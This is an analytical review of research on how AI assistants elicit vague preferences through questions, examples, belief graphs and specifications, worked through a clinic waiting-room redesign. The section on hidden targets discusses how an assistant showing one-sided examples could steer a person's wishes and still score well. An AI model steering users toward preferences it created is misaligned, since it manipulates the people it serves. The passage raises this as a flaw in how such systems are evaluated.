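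The scores probably exaggerate how often a plain question fails. COSHOP sorts features by comparing each customer's history with the catalog. If the customer chose a value more often than its share of the catalog would predict, the feature counts as a search feature. If the customer chose it about as often, the feature counts as an experience feature, and if the value is rare or the customer tended to avoid it, as a credence feature. The results are sometimes odd. The author's name is a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, so none of them can say which author they want until the agent has explained something. None of the clothes shoppers can say whether a garment should be waterproof without seeing examples. In the sweater study, by contrast, requests for explanations were uncommon and clustered around a few features, such as shoulder style. The program that interpreted the agents'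 messages also read their questions correctly only 74% of the time, so the agents must have lost some credit. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The finding that agents keep asking when they should be showing or explaining seems more likely to last than the scores.

### Training a model to explore and then refine

Kim and colleagues tried to change those habits through training. Their framework, DiscoverLLM, rewards a model for helping a simulated user work out what it wants. A language model builds the user's wants as trees from a finished piece, such as a short story. It lists the specific requirements the piece meets, makes them gradually vaguer, and arranges them with the vague ones at the root. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat." The average piece yielded about 27 wants in five or six trees.

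The simulated user begins with a few of the vaguest intents and can speak only about those it has discovered. After each reply from the assistant, its state changes by this rule:

> I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ { i in R(I_t) : φ(r_t, i) = 1 }

I_t is the set of intents discovered by turn t. R(I_t) contains the intents just below those in the trees, which are the only ones the user can discover next. The function φ equals 1 if the assistant's reply, r_t, either asks about an intent specifically or shows something that satisfies it. For example, a user who has discovered "pet" will discover "cat" after reading a draft with a cat in it. The open question "What type of pet?" won't lead the user to "cat", because the user has no answer yet.

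Related but wrong options also help the simulated user discover an intent. Each one, such as a dog when the intent is "cat", adds 0.25 toward a threshold that the simulator draws at random between 0 and 1 for each intent. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A reply offering a dog and a rabbit adds 0.5, which leaves 0.1 to go. One more wrong animal in the next reply moves "cat" from undiscovered to emerging, a halfway state in which the user can only hint, perhaps by asking for something smaller. Another round of near misses can move it to discovered. This is a crude but sensible model of how the essay writer learned from two drafts that were wrong in opposite directions.

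The assistant earns 1 point for each newly discovered intent and loses up to 1 point for length. For most of the training, the penalty began at 250 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) and grew by 0.001 for each extra token. A 750-token reply that discovered two new intents would earn 1.5.

Kim and colleagues generated training conversations by having two existing models each write a reply at every turn and continuing from the reply that scored higher. They used these conversations to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, either to imitate the higher-scoring replies, to learn from comparing them with the lower-scoring ones, or both. One version of Qwen was also trained by conversing directly with the simulated user.

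The training changed how often the models explored, by offering several options or asking questions, and how often they refined a single draft. In story writing, the original Qwen only refined in 91% of three-turn stretches. After imitation training alone, it explored too much, doing nothing else in 43% of them. The version with all the training stages had the most even mix and also uncovered the most intents. Refining helps with discovery because people often form specific wishes only after settling a broader one. For example, a user may not have a preference about a cat's color until the story includes a cat.

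In one test conversation, the user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the CEO, but was vaguely unhappy with the setting and technology in the first draft. The original Qwen kept making small revisions. The trained model instead offered three distinct directions. From these, the user realized that it wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology, and the next draft combined the two.

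Kim and colleagues scored each model by the share of intents it uncovered in five turns, excluding intents that all or none of the models found. Compared with good instructions alone, training raised Qwen's score from 39.0% to 45.2% for stories, from 41.3% to 48.2% for articles, and from 47.0% to 48.9% for drawings. Llama improved on stories and drawings but not on articles. Instructions alone were unreliable. When Llama was told to help users discover their intents, it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and it uncovered fewer intents than it had without that instruction. Even the best finished pieces met fewer than 40% of the most specific requirements. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to models offering options that tend to resemble one another.

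They also tested the system with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen over at least eight turns. People who used the trained model gave higher average ratings to both the conversation and the finished text, and they spent less time. Their ratings were already higher by the third turn. But the differences were not large. With the trained model, 84% rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the version that had only instructions. If the three groups were the same size, 84% and 80% differ by one person.

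In their comments, some participants said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs," while others found its options overwhelming or a bit standardized. Unlike the simulated users, these people had no hidden story for the model to find. A person who felt understood may have had a half-formed wish that the model brought out, or may have come to like whatever it offered, and the two probably feel the same to that person.

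### When to ask and when to show

Both systems suggest showing things sooner than most agents do, but people don't always want that at the start. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) had 328 people read eight scenarios in which someone seeks a recommendation, with wishes ranging from vague to definite, and pick the reply they would prefer in each. When the wishes were vague, most preferred a question about attributes, such as what kind of movies they like. As the wishes became more definite, more people preferred a choice between particular items, and in the later scenarios this was more popular than the attribute question. Only about a fifth to a quarter thought that either approach would do for every situation.

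The same shift from attributes to items appeared in an existing collection of conversations about films that annotators labeled. The most common label, at 47%, was for turns in which the system both mentions items and asks about attributes. The labels are rough because the annotators often disagreed about whether a turn called for learning preferences at all.

I think this is consistent with what COPREF predicts, given what the early questions are about. It seems at first to be the opposite, because examples ought to help most when wishes are vague.

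Genre is the most common search feature in COSHOP's film and book catalogs, so nearly anyone can answer a question about it, and the answer rules out most of the catalog. Examples are more useful afterward, when the remaining options differ in ways that are hard to put into words. For the clinic, that means asking about the budget and number of seats first, then showing three rooms that fit. However, the survey measured which reply people liked in an imagined conversation, and that may not be the reply that helps them most.

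### The hidden target

COPREF and DiscoverLLM both give the simulated user a target that exists before the conversation starts, and both let preferences grow but never change direction. Neither can therefore detect when an AI system steers a person toward a different goal.

Suppose the simulated manager's hidden target is the bare, pale room, and the agent shows only five lamplit rooms. Under COPREF's rules, the pictures make the manager aware of lighting as a feature, and the manager then asks for a bare, pale room because that is the target. In DiscoverLLM, the lamplit rooms count as near misses and move the manager toward discovering the bare one. A real manager might instead come to prefer lamplit rooms. An agent that showed a one-sided set of pictures could therefore score well in either system, and the score would not show how the same pictures affect a real person.

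Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may arrive with no direction at all, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. In their model, the assistant can only bring up possibilities the user is already disposed toward, "not direct them to new ones," so they call the process discovery rather than construction. Saracay and colleagues do call it construction, but in their model, too, every preferred value is there from the start, and only the person's awareness of it grows. They list two simplifications that they say make their users easier to help: a single example or explanation is always enough, and a preference never changes once formed. Their list omits the assumption that the preferred values exist from the start.

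Assuming that users have a target is practical because it provides an answer key, without which it is hard to score thousands of conversations automatically. Kim and colleagues also checked part of the assumption against their 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. That supports the rule that preferences accumulate, at least over a short writing task. But it is weak evidence that users had a target from the start, because someone who starts with no preference and adopts the assistant's would also show no reversal.

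Most other recent simulators make the same choice. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user has a hidden set of wishes and reveals each one when a question matches it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets the goal change during the conversation, but it starts from a fixed final goal and works backward to invent the earlier ones. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) keep the true task fixed while the user's description of it becomes more concrete. They found that real and simulated users led to similar results, but the real users were describing tasks they had already completed. Dai and colleagues say they could not run the same check for users with only an abstract idea of what they want, who are the subject of this section.

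*AcCoRD* (2026) comes closer with what it calls triggered preferences. A simulated shopper for running shoes doesn't know that carbon-fiber plates exist and can't be asked about them, but wants them as soon as the agent mentions a shoe that has them. Agents handled these preferences badly. On the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.80 out of 1 on ordinary unstated preferences and 0.23 on triggered ones. But the test's designers chose the plates in advance from the target product's features, so the shopper would not start wanting some other new feature if the agent mentioned it.

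The nearest thing to an exception is Drift-Bench++, from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026). When the agent asks about a topic where the simulated user's goal could change, the user may reconsider and adopt a new goal without stating it in full. The simulator picks the new goal from a prepared set of valid alternatives, so the agent can prompt a change but can't choose its direction. The agent does well if it keeps up with the new goal, and the score doesn't measure whether the person would be glad of the change.

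The assumption also limits how one can safely use the reward. The assistant gets a point for each new intent it finds, and when the tree is fixed, every such intent was already there. A real person has no such tree, so the assistant would get the same point for a wish it had created itself.

The main finding still holds that asking questions is not enough to help people who lack the knowledge or experience to answer them. But a hidden target represents someone who would recognize the right boots on sight better than it represents the manager choosing between two kinds of calm. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that cases like the manager's are common because people often form their preferences in the moment, and those preferences can differ depending on whether people choose among options, rate them or price them.

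A direct test would need real people who are not given a target. Researchers could take managers with equally vague requests, randomly assign them to see different sets of rooms, and compare what they ask for at the end. If the group that saw more lamplit rooms mostly wanted lamps, the pictures partly influenced their choice. Showing everyone the rooms they had missed and asking them again a month later would help distinguish preferences they stand by from ones they merely picked up. Until someone does this, a system that shows examples should at least show widely different ones, including a room it would not have recommended.

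## Asking with images, sketches and prototypes

The manager can also answer by sending a photograph of a hotel lobby, sketching where the chairs should go, pointing at the desk and saying "lower," or dragging a chair across a floor plan. Each can convey something that would take a long paragraph to write, but the system still has to guess about something else.

### What a person can show

Suppose the photograph shows a soft gray-green wall, lamps at sitting height, chairs in groups of three and an unhurried mood. The manager could hardly have described that green. But the system can't tell which of these the manager wants, and the photograph also shows things the manager may not want, such as a marble floor. A few words sent with it, such as "the lamps, not the floor," would remove much of the doubt.

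People notice the lack of pictures when they can use only words to describe what they want. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) had eight colleagues at Google DeepMind make pictures, stories and videos with an experimental tool. One found it easy to express how things in a scene related to each other but hard to convey a style. Another felt that using only language left most of the styling to the model.

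A sketch is better for showing arrangement. A few lines can put the desk at the back and turn the chairs toward the window, but the marks have no fixed meaning. In *SketchDynamics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people drew rough storyboards, which a model turned into short animations. An arrow could mean that an object should move or rotate, and the model often failed on ambiguous drawings. The researchers had the model ask about these drawings. For a traffic-light scene, it asked whether the car should start at once or after a delay. People found most of the questions reasonable and said that answering helped them develop the idea. Some intentions became clear only when people saw the animation, so the final version of the system let them draw on the animation's frames.

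Many designers talk while they sketch, and the talk can supply what the drawing leaves out. Shi, Herremans and Choo (2026), in *When Drawing Is Not Enough*, collected 58 toaster sketches from 11 people who spoke as they drew. An image model rendered each sketch twice, once from the drawing alone and once with an uncorrected transcript of the speech added. Another model rated how well each picture matched the designer's own summary of the idea. The median rating was 2 out of 7 without the speech and 7 with it. In one case, the software transcribed "three" as "tree," and the image model added trees around the toaster.

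That difference is probably larger than a person would see, because no human judged the pictures and the designers may have used similar words in their speech and their summaries. The experiment also didn't test speech alone, so it can't show how much the drawing added. Users of *SketchConcept* (2025), a product design tool that combines sketching and voice, rated this way of describing ideas 4.4 out of 5 on average. They most often complained that the tool couldn't produce reasonable images of very complex ideas or of things that don't exist in real life.

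Pointing helps show which object a remark is about. *CommSketch* (2026) describes GesPrompt, a system that interprets speech together with hand gestures in extended reality. If the manager points at the reception desk and says "lower," a system like this can detect the gesture's direction but can't determine whether the manager means the desk or the lamp on it.

A prototype lets people find out what something is like to use. If the clinic moves the chairs and plugs in two borrowed lamps for one Monday, the manager may discover that patients trip over the cord or can't hear their names called. Pictures don't convey sound, so a manager who sees only pictures will probably comment on looks, even if the real trouble is noise. A trial can still be hard to interpret, because if the day goes badly, the cause might be the layout, the lamps or an unusually busy Monday.

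*Editable Visual Design* (2026) describes a system that shows users a picture of how the finished piece might look before writing any code, because rejecting the direction at that stage wastes the least work.

Trying something can also make people want new things. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of computer-generated pages that users help shape, asked people whether each thing the page brought up was "already on my mind" or whether "seeing it gave me the idea." Any system that shows examples could ask the same question, though people may not always know the answer.

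### Pictures attached to questions

A picture can also help a person understand what the system is asking. Someone whose bicycle chain keeps skipping might type "bike repair" into a search engine. If the search engine asks which part needs fixing, a person who doesn't know the names of the parts can't answer, but they can find the right one in a picture.

Yuan, Siro and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Asking Multimodal Clarifying Questions in Mixed-Initiative Conversational Search*, using 4,969 questions on 298 search topics. They attached about three pictures to each question and paid people to answer as if they were looking for particular information. The answers averaged 10.8 words, compared with 8.1 in an earlier collection without pictures, and 3% were a plain yes or no, compared with 10%. Adding relevant pictures improved the search system's ability to find the right documents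 by up to 90% and helped more than adding random ones.

The comparison of answers is imperfect because the researchers took the text-only answers from an earlier project and had about a third of their own questions written to suit pictures. Longer answers also aren't always better. But the drop in yes-or-no replies is useful, because "no" often gives a search engine very little information.

### The belief graph

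After the manager answers, the system needs to record its updated estimate of what the manager wants. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a belief graph, a diagram of what the person probably wants in a picture, with a number for how sure the system is of each part.

Suppose a user asks for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table. A language model first lists the entities, or things that might be in the picture. Some come from the request, such as the breakfast and the table. Others only might appear, such as a fork, with a probability of 35%. The list also includes background items such as the style and the time of day. The model then lists each entity's attributes and gives every possible value a probability. The breakfast's cuisine might be American, at 9%, or Indian, or Faroese. Relations connect pairs of entities.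 For example, the breakfast is on the table, and the fork may be beside it. Each item also has an importance score from 0 to 1, because the cuisine affects the picture more than the type of wood does.

The simplest version of the system then multiplies each item's importance by its entropy, which is its uncertainty in bits, and asks about the item with the highest product. For the clinic, it might consider four wall colors equally likely (2 bits) and two seating layouts equally likely (1 bit). If color has an importance of 0.3 and layout 0.9, color scores 0.6 and layout scores 0.9, so the system asks about the layout. Including importance makes the system less likely to ask about wall color when the walls won't be painted. However, a language model guesses the importance scores, and the method ignores differences in what people find important.

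The system writes the question and offers a few likely answers. After the user replies, it combines everything it has learned into one longer prompt and builds a new graph from it. The user can also edit the graph directly, for example by removing the fork. The probabilities describe the prompts the system might write, which may differ from what the image generator would draw on its own.

Hahn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing questions. The first used the score, the second showed the graph to a language model and let it write any question, and the third gave the model only the conversation and some general principles, such as not repeating itself. Each version questioned a simulated user for 15 turns. On 30 artistic scenes, the version that chose questions without the graph did best. A measure of how well the final picture matched the target description was 0.35 with no questions,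 0.69 with the score, 0.86 with the graph and 0.96 with only the principles.

The score sometimes led to pointless questions, such as whether the picture should include a cake that the user had already mentioned. The version that read the graph relied too heavily on importance scores, so it did worse when those scores were wrong. The winning version asked broad or compound questions, such as whether the cake was on a plate or a stand and what its color and shape were. A simulated user doesn't get tired of answering such questions, so a test that counts only the number of turns favors them.

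Human raters also ranked the final pictures, and their rankings showed a more modest benefit for content. They saw four pictures at a time, one from each of the three versions that asked questions and one made without questions. A picture made with questions came first for content in 79% to 87% of cases, depending on the set of images, but picking at random would have given 75%. The results for style were clearer, at 84% to 97%. For content, the version that read the graph came first more often than the version without it on two of the three sets.

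A graph may still be useful if it gives people something to correct. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 88% said a graph of entities could help them, but only 53% thought it was likely or very likely to help.

### What later systems changed

Wang and Pushkarna's tool, the Proactive Co-Creator, lets people read and edit the graph. It hides the probabilities to avoid clutter. Solid borders mark things the user mentioned, and dashed borders mark things the model inferred, so the manager would see that the fish tank came from the request and that the model added the potted palm. Users can leave a choice to the model by pressing "You Decide". When they change the prompt, the tool updates only the affected parts of the graph. The aim is to let people correct the system's interpretation before they see a finished picture and their ideas become fixed.

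All eight participants said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. Four said the same of the graph, while two said it gave them less. One participant said the graph made them confident that the scene was as they pictured it, but another found that its structure didn't match how they were thinking. A third had chosen from the tool's options at every step and ended up unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Eight colleagues, most of them in AI research and engineering, are too few to settle much, but the results are another reason to think that the questions matter more than the graph.

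*ToMigo* (2026) adds reasons to the graph by linking a design's purpose to its concepts, content and style. The clinic's graph might link the lamps to the aim of making patients less nervous. If the lamps were impractical, the system could look for something else that served the same aim. It also asks about topics the user hasn't yet covered.

A system can also take into account how much effort its questions take to answer. *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MPQC, a system for designing webpages and ad banners. It plans several questions ahead and revises the plan during the conversation, a method borrowed from control engineering. Its questions can be open-ended, multiple-choice or yes-or-no. M R and colleagues explain that it adjusts its approach when the user answers or rejects a question, and that a simple reward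 steers it toward formats that take less effort.

Answers to easy questions often convey less information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice among four options at most 2, whereas an open-ended answer can carry much more. A manager who wants the chairs in a circle can quickly say no to "Should the chairs face the window?", but that answer doesn't tell the system about the circle. The system must therefore judge when one harder question would replace several easy ones, which is a good reason to plan ahead.

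In tests, A-MPQC produced designs closer to what the user intended than systems that always used one format, and with less estimated effort for the user. But a language model played the user and estimated the effort, so the tests don't show that people would find the conversations less tiring. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), a study of how designers collect briefs from clients, used a much cruder rule to save effort. Its chatbot asked a follow-up only if the client's written answer had fewer than 60 characters.

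### One difference or five

Picking a picture is another easy way to answer. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which feature to ask about by importance and uncertainty, much as the belief graph's score does, and then shows a picture of each option. Image generators start from random noise, so two pictures can differ in many unintended ways. The system therefore uses the same noise and settings for every option and changes only the words about that feature. Some unintended differences may remain, since a model asked for lamplight might also make the walls look warmer.

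Suppose the manager is shown two renderings of a waiting room that are identical except that one has lamps and the other has ceiling lights. If the manager picks the lamps and the choice is reliable, the system can infer that the manager prefers lamps, at least in a room like this one.

Now suppose the rooms differ in five ways. One has lamps, armchairs, seats in groups, green walls and plants. The other has ceiling lights, plain chairs, seats in rows, white walls and no plants. The manager picks the room with lamps again. For simplicity, assume that the features matter equally, that the system had no idea which version of each the manager preferred, and that the manager picks the room with more of the features they like. There are 32 possible sets of preferences, and 16 of them fit the choice. The manager likes everything about the chosen room in only one of those 16, and likes just three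 of its five features in ten of them. The choice raises the chance that the manager prefers lamps only from 50% to 69%.

The second comparison still has some value. Like the first, it rules out half of the 32 possibilities, and if the clinic had to furnish the room immediately, copying the chosen picture would get 3.4 features right on average, compared with 3 from knowing the preference on lamps and guessing the other four. But the system doesn't know which features to keep, so the answer gives it little guidance for drawing the next room. Five comparisons of one feature each would settle all five. In the ten cases where the chosen room has two disliked features, the manager's preference is also narrow enough that a small mistake could reverse the answer. And if the features don't matter equally, the manager may have picked the room just for its plants, in which case the clinic might buy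 18 armchairs that had nothing to do with the choice.

I think the system should start with widely different rooms, as advised earlier for someone with no settled preference, and then move to pairs with one difference. The first comparison helps the manager find a general direction, and the second shows which parts of the chosen room they like. The order matters because lamps that look good among armchairs may look silly above rows of plastic chairs. The system can also ask what the manager liked about the chosen room, though they may not be able to say.

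Wen and colleagues tested their system with 128 people, who had up to 15 minutes to make an image of their own idea. Half wrote and revised prompts by hand, and half answered picture questions. The second group rated the system 19.8% higher on how well it supported and matched their intentions, with no significant difference in workload. They found 53% of the questions useful. But the first group was asked no questions, so the study can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of being asked questions.

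The formula for choosing questions seems to have added little. In tests on professional design tasks with simulated users, similarity to the target picture was 0.47 without questions, 0.60 when a language model chose the questions by itself, and 0.61 with the formula. But good results took fewer rounds with the formula.

One participant's prompt began as 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds, it had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the bed. Wen and colleagues say such choices came from comparing pictures, and they describe this as helping people form an intention. A single session can't show whether the intention lasted.

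### Learning from the person's own changes

The system can also learn from what the manager changes. In *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) proposed this for professional designers, who often work out their goals as they go. They argue that the usual methods suit such people badly, because learning from demonstrations often assumes that people can show exactly what they want, and asking them to compare designs can take hundreds of questions.

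Their assistant treats a design as a series of changes. It keeps many hypotheses about the designer, each combining a possible goal with a possible way of reasoning, including its limits and biases. At each step it suggests one change and shows the consequences, such as the added expense. The designer accepts the suggestion or does something else, and the assistant gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that move was likely. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give the probability that the designer switches to the suggestion as

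> p = exp(βd) / (1 + exp(βd))

Here d is how much better the suggestion is than the designer's own idea, judged by the designer's goal, and β is how reliably the designer acts on such differences.

Suppose the assistant suggests removing four chairs from the waiting room. Let d be 1 if the manager cares most about quiet and −1 if the manager cares most about seats, and let β be 2. The manager would then accept 88% of the time if quiet matters most and 12% of the time if seats do. If the assistant initially considered both priorities equally likely, a refusal should make it 88% sure that the manager cares most about seats.

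But perhaps the manager dislikes big changes. Suppose such a person would refuse 60% of the time if they cared most about quiet, and 95% of the time if they cared most about seats. The same refusal would then imply only a 61% chance that the manager cares most about seats. An assistant that ignores this habit will treat the refusal as stronger evidence than it is. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that watching what people do isn't always enough to tell a bias from a preference.

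De Peuter and colleagues tested the method on planning a day trip with 100 possible sights and a 12-hour limit. In 200 simulated runs, designers with the assistant planned better trips and improved them faster. Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity* reports De Peuter's estimate that the assistant saves about a third of the designer's effort, including decisions and rounds of revision.

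That estimate applies only to simulated designers, and the saving for real people could be much smaller. The researchers drew each simulated designer from a set of hypotheses the assistant already had, so it started with the right general theory of how these designers think and only had to fill in the details. The formal model also gives the designer one fixed goal, even though the argument for the method is that goals develop during the work.

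In De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, giving advice worked better than first learning the goal and then taking over. Combining advice with automation worked better still, but it was less safe because the person could no longer reject every bad suggestion. De Peuter expects the method to be worthwhile in fields such as drug design, where people can reuse the same system many times, but not for one-off designs. An ordinary assistant can still apply the basic idea to a one-off design like the waiting room. If the manager keeps dragging the fish tank back to its corner, the assistant should stop moving it and ask whether it has to stay there.

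## Writing the answers down as a specification

By now the clinic manager has answered some questions about the waiting room, picked some pictures and dragged the fish tank back to its corner. A builder can't work from a mixture of typed replies, picture choices and the system's own guesses. Turning these into one document takes many small decisions, and the manager can correct them only if the document shows them.

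### A chart of the open choices

Morphological analysis, a method that Fritz Zwicky set out in 1967, breaks a problem into independent dimensions and lists the options on each. For the waiting room, the chart might start like this:

| Dimension | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 22 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Arrangement | Rows | Around the walls | Small groups | Facing the window |
| Light | Ceiling lights | Dimmed ceiling lights | Lamps | Lamps and ceiling lights |
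| Talk at the desk | Audible everywhere | Audible nearby | Only a murmur | Inaudible |
| News of the wait | Ask at the desk | Receptionist calls out | Screen | Text message |

These five rows describe 1,024 possible rooms, too many for anyone to compare, but the manager can answer five questions. This works only if each answer is roughly independent of the others. Seats in small groups take up more floor space than seats in rows, so 22 of them may not fit. The system has to rule out combinations that don't fit before offering them.

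The system then fills in the answers it has. The manager chose the layout with 18 seats where conversations at the desk can't be overheard, and preferred lamps when two pictures differed only in the lighting. The specification still lacks the arrangement and how people will be told about the wait.

*Turning Intent into Specifications* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Buddy, built mainly at Red Hat, that automates this method for software. Buddy first drafts the whole document from the user's request and lists the assumptions it had to make and the questions it could not settle. From these it builds a chart of 8 to 12 dimensions, each with four options that a non-technical person could have an opinion about. The chart for a personal website might include privacy, with options from fully public to invitation only, but it would not include the choice of database.

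Buddy also leaves out any capability that the request doesn't mention, so that its questions don't enlarge the project. This is a sensible default for software, where it's easy to add unneeded features, but it would be a poor rule for the clinic. "Make our waiting room calmer" doesn't mention text messages, but the best remedy might be to let patients wait elsewhere and text them when it's their turn.

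### Three simulated users who must agree

Buddy tries to settle part of the chart itself so that it can ask the user fewer questions. It reads the user's past conversations about other projects and extracts a profile and a summary of how the person behaves. Each item in the profile has evidence, such as a quotation, and a label marking it as a fact, a soft preference or a hard constraint.

Buddy then creates three simulated users. All three see the summary. One also sees the full profile, one sees the profile with a random 20% of its items removed, and one sees no profile. Each picks an option on every dimension and reports whether it is confident. Buddy makes a choice without asking the person only if all three confidently pick the same option. It asks the person about the rest, updates the document and reviews it for gaps, unrequested features and contradictions.

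Removing part of the profile is a reasonable precaution, because a choice that stays the same afterward probably doesn't depend on one doubtful item. But agreement among the simulated users is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each one matches the person's real preference 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options. A unanimous choice would be right 99.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always made the same errors. Buddy's simulated users run on the same model and read the same summary, so the true figure is probably well below 99.8%. The summary may also describe preferences that don't apply to the new project.

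### SpecBench

To test Buddy, Wang and colleagues built SpecBench, a benchmark with 50 software tasks, including an appointment system for a clinic, and 48 personas, which are invented users played by language models. One persona, Maya Chen, runs a small yoga studio, tracks bookings in a shared spreadsheet and won't spend more than $20 a month. Each persona rewrites every request in its own voice and answers 80 multiple-choice design questions about it. The researchers excluded any question on which the persona has no preference.

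In the first test, the agent sees the request, a summary of the persona's past conversations and the 80 design questions. It can ask the persona up to 5 or 10 questions of its own, and then predicts the persona's answers to all 80. In the second test, the agent gets no list of design questions. It interviews the persona and writes a specification in nine sections, from core features to what is out of scope. Three language models, each playing the persona, then rate the specification from 1 to 5 on coverage, precision, consistency, insight and readability.

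| Agent | Questions asked, of 10 (first test) | Runs stopped early (first test) | Cases where 10 questions improved predictions | Document score, of 5 (second test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy | 10.0 | 0% | 92% | 4.28 |
| Claude Code | 10.0 | 1% | 80% | 4.24 |
| Cursor CLI | 9.9 | 3% | 78% | 4.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 9.2 | 17% | 61% | 3.52 |

Wang and colleagues compare Gemini CLI to an overconfident solo developer because it stopped early in about one run in six, which its instructions allowed only if it could predict all 80 answers. But it asked 9.2 questions on average, so its larger problem may have been asking poor questions or using the answers poorly. In almost two cases in five, asking ten questions did not improve its predictions at all.

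The other agents nearly always used their full allowance of questions. That seems reasonable in the first test, where ten questions can't cover 80 choices. In the second test, extra questions seemed to add little, but Claude Code and Cursor CLI kept asking whenever something was unclear. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code* (2026), a short account of the same project, concludes that these agents have no good strategy for deciding which ambiguities matter most.

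Buddy's documents scored only slightly higher for quality than Claude Code's, 4.28 against 4.24. Both ran on Opus 4.6, so the comparison is a fair test of Buddy's procedure. Buddy asked far fewer questions in this test, so the chart and the simulated users seem to save the person effort without making the document much better.

Even the saving may be smaller with real people. Opus 4.6 ran Buddy's simulated users and also played a third of the personas whose preferences Buddy had to predict. A model's preferences are probably easier for that same model to predict than a real person's. The models that played the personas also judged the documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users differ fundamentally from real ones.

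### Stated, inferred or assumed

A finished document tends to look equally certain throughout, even when the person asked for one line and the system made up the next. A simple remedy is to mark each line. "Stated" means that the manager said it or confirmed it. "Inferred" means that the system concluded it from something the manager said or did. "Assumed" means that the system had to choose something and had no evidence from the manager. A short specification for the waiting room might read:

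| Requirement | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 18 seats, two with space for a wheelchair | Stated | The manager chose this layout and accepted the loss of four seats |
| Nobody seated can make out what a patient says at the desk | Stated | The manager's reason for choosing the layout |
| No piped music | Stated | Answer to a direct question |
| No drilling in the outer wall | Stated | The landlord's rule, as the manager reported it |
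| Total cost below $6,000 | Stated | Answer to a direct question |
| The fish tank stays in its present corner | Inferred | The manager kept moving it back |
| Lamps replace the ceiling lights during opening hours | Inferred | The manager preferred lamps in two otherwise matching pictures |
| All work happens on Sundays | Inferred | The clinic is open from Monday to Saturday |
| The $6,000 includes delivery and labor | Assumed | The manager gave only a figure |
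| At least half of the chairs have arms | Assumed | Arms help some patients stand up |
| The system may not change the appointment book | Assumed | Nobody discussed it |

With these marks, the manager can skim the first five lines and read the other six carefully. The line about lamps goes further than the evidence, because someone who prefers lamps in a picture may still want a ceiling light for reading a form. A wrong guess about chair arms is easy to fix, but a wrong guess about labor could put the whole plan over budget. Buddy's draft therefore rates the importance of each assumption, and a column for that would be useful here. The seating arrangement and how to tell people about the wait are still undecided, so the system should list them as questions at the bottom instead of inventing answers.

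Buddy keeps these distinctions while it works but removes them from the final document. Under its instructions, it can't use marks such as "inferred" there. It must omit uncertain guesses, because "a gap is better than a wrong commitment," but present obvious ones as recommended defaults without calling them assumptions. It must also add two or three practical details that the user did not request. One of Buddy's specifications, for a tool that checks models for bias, includes a warning when a group has fewer than 30 samples. The warning is probably good advice, but a reader can't tell whether the user asked for it.

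GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of templates and commands for coding agents that Microsoft (2025) introduced to developers, keeps a better record. Its *speckit-clarify* command has the agent rate each area of a specification as clear, partial or missing, then ask up to five questions, one at a time. After each answer, the agent adds the question and answer to a dated list in the document and revises the specification to match. A reader can later trace a requirement to the reply behind it. However, the questions come with a suggested answer that the user can accept by typing "yes," and a reader can't tell from the list whether the user preferred that answer or just wanted to finish.

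### When the answers contradict each other

Suppose the manager said on Monday to keep all 22 seats and on Wednesday chose the layout with 18. Following the latest answer is often right, but the manager may not have noticed that the layout loses four seats, and the system can find out with one question. If the manager accepts the loss, the first line of the specification can record that, so that nobody who finds Monday's message reopens the matter.

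Buddy gives anything the user confirmed priority over anything it inferred. If the user picks two options on the same dimension, Buddy combines them where it can. Otherwise it keeps the one that better fits the user's other confirmed preferences and notes the trade-off. It also checks sections against each other to make sure that every core feature appears in the schedule and that nothing listed as out of scope appears elsewhere as work to do.

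It is easy to write a contradiction without noticing, and Buddy's own instructions contain one. They call for two or three dimensions about the project's scope, such as which capabilities to defer, but later forbid any dimension about what ships first and what ships later.

A sound specification must do more than avoid contradictions. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents find flaws in software designs, draws three criteria from an international standard: a specification should be well defined (unambiguous), consistent with the existing system and its design principles, and effective (able to solve the problem that prompted it).

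One of the flawed designs in the test was a plan for sharing processors in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The plan was meant to stop large jobs from blocking each other, but two jobs that each needed four processors could still take two apiece and wait forever for the rest. An engineer could have built exactly what the plan described and still had the original problem.

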